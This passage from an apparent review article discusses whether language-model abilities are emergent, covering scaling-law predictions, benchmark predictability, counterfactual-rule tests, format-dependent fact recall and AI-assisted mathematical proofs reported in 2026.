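|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 24% | 62% |

On a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models would probably score zero on all three tasks. The middle column would then look like a typical emergent ability, although it follows the law exactly.

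The researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the performance of the largest. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.99%, which matched the measured rate. For a second series of models, trained on a different mixture of text, they predicted 4.40% and measured 4.28%.

The method reverses two of Wei's labels. Wei's manual sorting labeled Emoji Movie, which asks for the film title represented by a row of emojis, as emergent. But its performance followed the law, with a predicted success rate of 0.31% and a measured rate of 0.26%. Wei put "unnatural in-context learning", a set of eight small tasks with deliberately odd patterns, in the smoothly improving group, but performance on five of the eight grew faster than the law predicts. The smallest models never solved the other three, even in 100,000 attempts,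 so the researchers left those unclassified.

The two studies covered different parts of the curves, because Wei's largest model had 540 billion parameters. For Emoji Movie, the researchers also prompted for step-by-step reasoning and removed films whose titles are common words. They used only 20 questions for each unnatural task.

Under this definition, needing several steps does not make an ability emergent. If each step follows the law at its own speed, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one eventually limits the whole task, so progress slows down. If four equally difficult steps improve at the same speed, each with success rate p, the task's success rate P is p⁴, so −ln P is four times −ln p at every size. This shifts the curve without bending it. Multiplying the steps' success rates can therefore make a gain look abrupt on an ordinary plot without any acceleration in this sense.

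The researchers suggest that performance on some tasks accelerates because a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and, as it grows, switches from one that improves slowly to one that improves quickly. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better than the plain law, but it also has more adjustable constants, so a better fit was likely anyway. The researchers call their test of the idea superficial.

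### How many tasks improve predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. They plotted scores against loss instead of model size. A task counted as predictable if a simple transformation of the loss, such as raising e to that power, turned the curve into something close to a straight line. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. The other 28 fell into five groups:

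| Group | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Scores change direction |
| Noisy | Scores improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Scores show no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Scores follow an S-shaped curve |

So a task can be hard to forecast without being emergent. The 39% also depends on how close to a straight line a curve has to be to count, and Lourie and colleagues give no numerical limit.

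They compared Gadre's results with 200 checkpoints from the DataDecide project to see whether tasks stay in their groups. The two projects shared ten tasks and some of the same training text, but differed in architecture, prompts and other details. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results and predictable in DataDecide's, perhaps partly because Gadre's version had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in DataDecide because the models' losses were too similar, but showed a trend across the wider range of losses in Gadre's models. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

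Lourie's group left out a tenth task, SIQA, because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers, and Gadre's group had used that version for at least some of its experiments. A mistake in the test can therefore produce a strange curve.

The apparent relationship between loss and task performance can also depend on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the two curves separated and C4 seemed to be much better training text, so a plot of all the models together would have looked scattered. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text seemed better. In both tasks, the models' answers stayed the same and only the measured loss,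 plotted on the horizontal axis, changed.

### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards list far more models than a research group could train, but they differ in size, training text, architecture and later training all at once. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a simple power law can't describe such a mixture of model families and overlapping benchmarks.

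Mixing model families can create an apparent jump. Suppose an old family has models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters that score 26, 28 and 30%, and a newer one has models with 8, 14 and 32 billion that score 60, 64 and 68%. On a single plot, accuracy doubles between 7 and 8 billion parameters, though neither family improved suddenly. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) analyse large collections of results statistically in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, and note that researchers still disagree about how much scale, architecture and type of training each contribute to performance.

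Another option is to estimate the best score models can reach instead of a typical one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated such limits from the Open LLM Leaderboard and checked them against newer models, including 90 built on one small Qwen3 base model. The limits held for most tasks, but several newer models exceeded them on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Even a limit based on many models can therefore become outdated.

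### A curve describes more than the task

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, define emergence as a property of a combination of model family, task, metric and prompt. They tested four sizes of CodeGen, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating between programming languages and describing code changes. For each combination, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the number of parameters. They called an ability emergent if the scores were on average more than 10 percentage points from the line, and found none.

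In one bug-fixing test, the four models got 0, 0, 0 and 1 of 100 answers exactly right. BIG-Bench's formula fails here because it divides by the median step, which is zero. O'Brien's rule reasonably does not count this result as emergent, but it would also exclude the standard example of emergence, GPT-3's three-digit addition. Those scores are on average only 0.7 points from a straight line, because the largest model is so much bigger than the others that the line passes close to every point. With size on a logarithmic axis, as in most scaling plots, the average distance is 13.6 points and the same ability counts as emergent.

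O'Brien's list should also include the training text and the random seed. Lourie's group found that the training text can shift a performance curve, and in small models the seed can determine whether the curve jumps or rises steadily.

Even if researchers kept all of these the same, they couldn't tell from the shape of a curve how a model solves the task. Wei's smoothly improving group includes both questions about facts from Wikidata, which a model can answer from memory, and "list functions", where it has to work out a rule from examples. The emergent group is just as mixed, and includes questions about Hindu mythology and sorting words into alphabetical order. A jump on a multiple-choice test may only mean that the model has learned to answer with a letter. To find out whether a task needs more than memory, researchers have to change the task or control what the model has seen in training.

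## Which tasks need an emergent ability?

Researchers can sort tasks by what it takes to solve them rather than by their scaling curves. On this approach, a task doesn't need an emergent ability if a model can solve it by simpler means. The model might have memorized the answer. It might have learned enough about linguistic form to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". Or it might extrapolate a little from familiar text in a direction the prompt indicates, as when it is given the definition of an invented word and then uses the word correctly.

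Whether a task needs an emergent ability depends on which simpler mechanisms one assumes a model can use. Bender and others, who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, described language models as stringing together likely words, which credits them only with memory and knowledge of linguistic form. In 2024, Lu, Tayyar Madabushi and others added in-context learning and argued that the three together explain the abilities that Wei's group had called emergent. Researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 thought that the models were doing more than this.

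In this section, a task needs an emergent ability only if memory, form and extrapolation guided by the prompt are not enough to do it. This is narrower than the sense used so far, in which naming the capital of Burkina Faso is an emergent ability if large models can do it and small ones can't, even though it takes only memory.

### Extrapolation guided by the prompt

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi give the most detailed version of this proposal in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025, revised October 2026). They argue that models solve reasoning tasks by "context-directed extrapolation". Training gives a model priors, or expectations about what goes with what. The prompt selects the relevant priors, and the model extends them to the case at hand.

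Bonial and colleagues give the example of the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answers 12, following the pattern in the examples, although 11 follows "8 + 3 =" in almost any ordinary text. Examples like these show a base model what to do, while an instruction-tuned model can follow a written instruction instead. Bonial and colleagues concede that for base models their account is indistinguishable from stochastic parroting, because the examples could form a long context that makes the right answer probable. They also hold that base models solve such tasks only when the prompt contains examples. That claim is too strong for simple arithmetic, since the largest GPT-3 model solved 34% of three-digit additions without examples.

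To describe how far extrapolation can go, Bonial's group borrows three levels from a 2002 revision of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to describe what students should master. Remember means retrieving knowledge. Understand means grasping what information means, so that a student who has learned what a verb is can explain it, give examples and recognise familiar verbs. Apply means using a procedure in a given situation, and the group adds that the situation must be new and that the useful generalization must not already be given. Their example is a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language. They claim that language models reach Understand but not Apply.

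Their evidence that models do more than repeat text comes mainly from newly invented expressions. After one example defining "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity, models correctly interpreted new uses of the phrase, which could not have been in their training text. The WinoDict benchmark gives a similar result for made-up words that the prompt defines.

Bonial and colleagues' evidence that models fall short of Apply comes partly from counterfactual variants, which are familiar tasks with a changed rule. For example, 46 + 37 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where a carry is worth nine instead of ten. In a 2024 study, Wu and others found that the largest models of the time did worse on base-9 arithmetic and other changed tasks than on the usual versions, though still better than chance. Bonial and colleagues infer that the models' skill was tied to the familiar setting.

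They also cite *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which found that models become worse at continuing random sequences when the tokens are rare in the pretraining text. An induction head that had learned a fully general copying rule should copy rare tokens as well as common ones. The result ties copying to the training text, but it doesn't rule out a general rule, because a model gets little training on rare tokens and may apply the right rule to a poor representation of them.

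### Two predictions and a falsifier

Bonial and colleagues predict that models will give very uneven results on Apply-level tests when their priors are weak or ambiguous, even if they do well at the lower levels. They also predict that changes to a prompt that keep its meaning will affect results more than changes that keep its surface form but disrupt the cue that selects the right prior. This second prediction seems backwards, because if the cue guides the model, disrupting it should do the most damage.

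They judge that both predictions are supported, but the supporting results already existed when they wrote. Uneven results also have other explanations. For example, a model that occasionally makes mistakes in long calculations will get some attempts right and others wrong, however well it has learned the procedure.

They write that a model would show their account to be incomplete if it kept up Apply-level performance when changes to the context explicitly ruled out its training priors. But elsewhere they set two conditions for testing Apply at all. Researchers must be able to guarantee that memory is not the likely explanation, and must show that success can't be due to extrapolation guided by the context. The second condition makes this way of falsifying the account nearly circular, because nobody can use a success as evidence against extrapolation until they have excluded extrapolation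 by other means.

The checklist they derive from the account is useful whether or not the account is right. They ask the makers of a benchmark to state whether it measures an ability or just competence on realistic questions. They also ask for small edits that reverse the correct answer, and for versions that replace familiar names and situations with unfamiliar ones. Suppose a guest in a story tells her host that she dislikes apple pie, not knowing that the host has baked one. If an edit changes the pie to a cherry cake, the remark is no longer a blunder, and a model that still calls it a blunder is probably relying on how such stories usually go.

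Bonial and colleagues also want benchmark makers to try several paraphrases of each question, report the spread of scores and check for overlap with common training corpora. They ask reviewers to require at least one counterfactual control before accepting a strong claim about reasoning, and they ask developers to disclose the later training that affects reasoning. Organisations that use a model should periodically rerun a few changed-rule questions, because ordinary benchmarks may miss a decline.

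### Do the old failures persist?

The other main failure that Bonial's group cites is on a test in which the model must recognise and pinpoint a faux pas like the guest's. In 2023, the top scorers, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, got 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and is tiny by current standards. Bonial's group cites no newer score, so this result is weak evidence about 2026 models.

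A low score on arithmetic with changed rules could mean that the model used the usual rule or that it made a mistake applying the new one. In the base-9 sum above, an answer of 83 suggests the model added in base 10, while 74 suggests it forgot to carry. *MatheMagic* (2025) separates the two kinds of error by counting how often a model's wrong answer would be right in ordinary arithmetic. Models had to infer the changed rule from examples. Larger models, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, began to adapt but still reverted to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain. Weaker models kept reverting even with many examples.

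*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found the same tendency after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a comparison set but 41.2% on questions with counterfactual premises, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both models are small, and reinforcement learning had rewarded them for solving problems in which the usual rules hold.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test of eight open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models came from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and had between 1.5 and 120 billion parameters. They added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, with 50 problems of each kind and 32 attempts at each problem.

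In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was much harder, and on average 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. The results for two DeepSeek models show how much depends on the task and the number of attempts:

| Task in base 7 | Model size | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | 1.5 billion | 8% | 98% |
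| Multiplying six-digit numbers | 14 billion | 14% | 84% |
| Multiplying numbers of seven or more digits | 1.5 billion | 0% | 0% |

Random guessing can't explain the first row. Two three-digit numbers in base 7 have nearly 600 possible sums, so 32 random guesses would include the right one only about 5% of the time. Even this very small model can therefore carry out the changed procedure, but not reliably. In the second row, the 14-billion-parameter model would have solved about 99% of the problems within 32 attempts if it had the same 14% chance on each. It solved 84%, so some problems were much harder for it than others.

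These results support the claim that models perform worse when a rule changes, but not that they are generally unable to follow the changed rule. However, changing the base also makes a calculation harder in itself. *Absurd World* (2026) proposes changing a task's rules while holding its complexity constant. Any remaining drop in performance would then come from the conflict between the new rules and those the model learned in training.

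Working through the problem in writing seems to reduce that loss. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a simulated software service will behave after its rules are changed. On the 37 steps where the change took effect, DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 54.1% when it answered directly and 78.4% when it reasoned first, a gain of nine correct predictions. *CTE-Bench* describes this small trial as preliminary, but the trial does compare the same model with reasoning switched off and on.

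### Knowing the fact but failing the question

A question that seems to need only memory can require something more because of its format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published many checkpoints. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format. They counted a fact as usable in a format when the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6, and a format as mastered once a quarter of the facts were usable in it.

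| Format | Example | Mastered at |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Step 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___ | Step 70,000 |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Step 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | Step 99,000 |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | Step 868,000 |
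| Verification | The capital city of France is Paris: true or false? | Long-context stage, after main pretraining |

The open question and multiple choice each came only one checkpoint, or about 14,000 steps, after the format before them, and a slightly different threshold could change those gaps. The delay before the last two formats is far too long to be explained that way. The model could complete the sentence about Paris hundreds of thousands of steps before it could reliably pick the city that isn't the capital, although choosing between two options requires less knowledge of the fact than producing the name does.

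Difficulty following instructions can't be the whole reason, because the fill-in-the-blank prompts also contained instructions and the model mastered them at the same time as plain completion. Negative multiple choice requires the model to retrieve the right answer and then reject it. Verification requires it to compare the stored fact with a statement and express the result as a word. If these operations improve late, scores on a benchmark in one of these formats may jump long after the model has learned the facts it covers.

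Learning a format didn't let the model use every fact it knew in that format. Elhelo and colleagues looked at cases where the model could use a fact in one format and had mastered a second format for other facts. In 47.9% of these cases, it couldn't use the fact in the second format. The figure was almost the same for a version with 32 billion parameters. Facts carried over to other formats more often when the model could first produce them freely than when it could first only pick them from a list.

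The researchers also searched finished models for small groups of attention heads and other components that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a group lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, but on other facts or formats by at most 8%. The researchers trained the search to find groups with this property, so the result shows that such groups exist but doesn't show that the formats share no components. In a test with Gemma 2, letting the model reason before answering recovered much of the lost accuracy, apparently because it could then retrieve the fact using components that served other formats.

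So "recalling a capital" is several tasks. A model can complete the sentence from memory alone, but to answer the true-or-false question it also needs to perform an operation on that memory, and this operation developed much later.

### Four tasks worked through

The table applies the proposal to four tasks to illustrate how the sorting works. Nobody has confirmed the verdicts by running all the tests.

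| Task | Simpler explanation | Test that would exclude it | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a capital city | The model remembers the fact | Retrain without any text that links the city to the country | Memory is enough for completion, but not for every form of the question |
| Three-digit addition | The model remembers sums, or uses rules of thumb drawn from similar ones | Use sums known to be absent from training, longer numbers and another base | Needs more than memory; extrapolation remains possible |
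| Addition with a hidden extra 1 | The model copies an answer from the prompt, or knows this kind of puzzle | Leave the required answer out of the examples and choose a new hidden rule at random | Needs in-context learning |
| A new mathematical proof | The model retrieves a published proof or slightly adapts one | Choose an unsolved problem and compare the proof with the closest earlier arguments | Needs more than memory; open beyond that |

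For ordinary addition, the best evidence that GPT-3 didn't memorize the answers is Brown's search of its training text, which found very few of the test problems. It is harder to rule out that a model uses rules of thumb. For example, it could estimate the size of the answer from the leading digits and get the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. Such a model would do well on 412 + 325 but often fail on 487 + 516, where carrying changes every digit except the last. Comparing accuracy on sums with and without carrying would therefore be a better test for such rules than the overall score.

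*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tests addition with a hidden extra 1 and shows how to rule out the easiest shortcut, copying the answer from an earlier example. The model sees 32 examples such as 4 + 3 = 8 and must then answer a new sum. The test items were chosen so that copying would fail, so an induction head that repeats a token is not enough. The model has to find the operation, adding one, and apply it to a sum it works out itself.

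This looks like Apply by Bonial's own definition, because the model has to find a generalization that the prompt never states and use it on a new item. Bonial and colleagues classify it lower because they think whoever chose the examples has already done the hard part by pointing out the pattern. But a teacher who sets a puzzle also chooses the clues, and we would still credit a student with solving it.

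### What the simpler explanation leaves unexplained

A task that a model solves through in-context learning may still need an emergent ability, because in-context learning may itself be one. One-layer models never showed it on Olsson's measure, and larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples. Berti and colleagues list "emergent abilities are in-context learning" as one of the definitions in use. Bonial and colleagues themselves attribute jumps on benchmarks to in-context learning, which they say becomes more powerful with scale until it can handle a given task.

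That would still be a significant simplification, because one general ability with many uses would replace a long list of separate emergent abilities. In about 1,000 experiments, Lu's group found that the tasks instruction-tuned models solved without examples overlapped heavily with those base models solved with examples. The overlap suggests a common mechanism, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier than others for any method.

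Whether a task needs an emergent ability also depends on the training text. Addition in base 9 was a fair test of applying an unfamiliar rule when few developers had thought of it. Once it became a known benchmark, developers could generate any number of base-9 exercises, and a later model might pass through practice alone, without the ability the task used to test. A classification therefore has to specify the training text as well as the task, but the methods for tracing abilities to their sources are still too unreliable to do this for most skills.

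Bonial's group recognizes the problem for instruction tuning. A model that trains on questions about social situations at work and then answers questions about social situations at home has generalized, but only a short way. The whole proposal depends on how far a model must generalize before "extrapolation" stops being an adequate description, and the group gives no measure of that distance.

Bonial and colleagues' account can be made to fit any success. When models label film reviews correctly after the examples have swapped "positive" and "negative", or replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar", Bonial and colleagues say the models are completing a pattern. When models fail in base 9, they say that relevant priors were scarce. But swapped labels also go against the model's priors, so the account could have explained failure on that task too.

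With artificial tasks, researchers can set in advance how far a test is from the training data. In their letter-string experiment, Yuan's group knew which operations the model had practised and how many it had chained together, so "two steps longer than anything in training" had an exact meaning. A claim that the model can extrapolate by two steps but not five would be easy to refute if it were false.

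### New proofs as test cases

Mathematical research is a harder test for the proposal than any benchmark, because an unsolved problem has no answer that a model could have memorized. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools were familiar but their use in that area appeared to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Scientific American described a proof from August as a combination of methods that people had already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions.

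Bonial's group defines Apply as using previously learned information to solve a new, unseen problem. A new proof that combines known methods fits this definition, and most human proofs are of that kind, so these descriptions don't have to be read as support for extrapolation. At least some AI systems have therefore reached Apply, unless such a proof counts only as Understand, in which case Apply requires more than the definition states.

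The exponential time hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, which adds another difficulty. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. It holds that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contradicts the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, which also counts the solutions, and the proof exists in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

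OpenAI had announced its own refutation shortly before, also with a Lean proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many results about how hard other problems are. Much of the material available to a model on the subject therefore took the hypothesis as a working assumption. A model that only extended the prevailing view would have kept deriving consequences from it. The priors that helped must have been about methods, and they had to outweigh the expectation in the literature that the hypothesis was true.

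This comes close to meeting Bonial's falsifier, but doesn't quite. The falsifier requires researchers to change the context to rule out the relevant priors. Nobody has shown that the known techniques in the training text didn't help, and they surely did. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, so specialists could quickly absorb and rework at least the central argument.

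### What if the model had tools?

Bonial and colleagues limit their claims to models that work with text alone. They exclude agents, models with tools, and systems that combine a language model with other kinds of program, because outside memory, feedback and exact computation can change a system's abilities. Their claims therefore don't apply to some of the best-known results of 2026.

Anthropic describes one of them in detail, a new lower bound, found in August, related to the Riemann zeta function. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session lasting a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts, partly to check ideas against known zeros of the function. In September, OpenAI announced a disproof of the claim that fluids always flow smoothly under the Navier–Stokes equations. According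 to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents produced it.

The exclusion is reasonable for tasks that a tool can do by itself. A model that multiplies in base 7 by running a line of Python has shown only that it can write the code. In research, however, an agent can use scripts to test its ideas, discard hundreds of bad ones and keep a rare good one, much as a checker turns a low success rate per attempt into a high pass@k. The model in these runs still had to propose the ideas and write the scripts.

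The exclusion may also cover the 3-SAT algorithm, depending on whether the model used tools, for example to run experiments, while searching for it. In the abstract, Anthropic credits an internal research model with the discovery but doesn't mention whether it used tools. Formal checking afterward wouldn't matter, since it confirms a proof without helping to find it.

A fairer test of the account would give a model an unsolved problem and no tools, and have people or Lean check only the finished proof. OpenAI released the prompt that led to the August proof, so outsiders with access to the model could also follow Bonial's checklist and try paraphrases. If the proof appeared with only one wording, that would support the idea that the prompt selects what the model draws on, while success with many wordings would mean the result depended less on how someone steered the model.

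### Nobody has tested the sorting across many tasks

No one has yet systematically tested a classification of tasks by whether they need an emergent ability. Bonial and colleagues work through a few examples and provide a grid of expected successes and failures, but not a labelled list of tasks. Lu's experiments cover many combinations of model and task, but they test whether in-context learning and instruction tuning succeed on the same tasks, not which tasks need an emergent ability. Krakauer and colleagues would look for a compact internal mechanism behind each ability, but researchers have not done this for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

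In a proper test, people would first independently sort a large set of tasks by whether they need an emergent ability, before seeing any scores. If two people each split 100 tasks evenly between the two groups, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so they would have to agree on many more for the categories to be meaningful. Researchers would then change the rules of every task while keeping its difficulty constant. Scores should fall much more on the tasks judged not to need an emergent ability, because the familiar text that had been enough to solve them would no longer apply.

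Researchers running such a test would also have to know what text the models were trained on. OLMo comes close to meeting this requirement because its developers publish the training text as well as the checkpoints. Only the companies that trained the models that produced the proofs of 2026 could run the test on those models.
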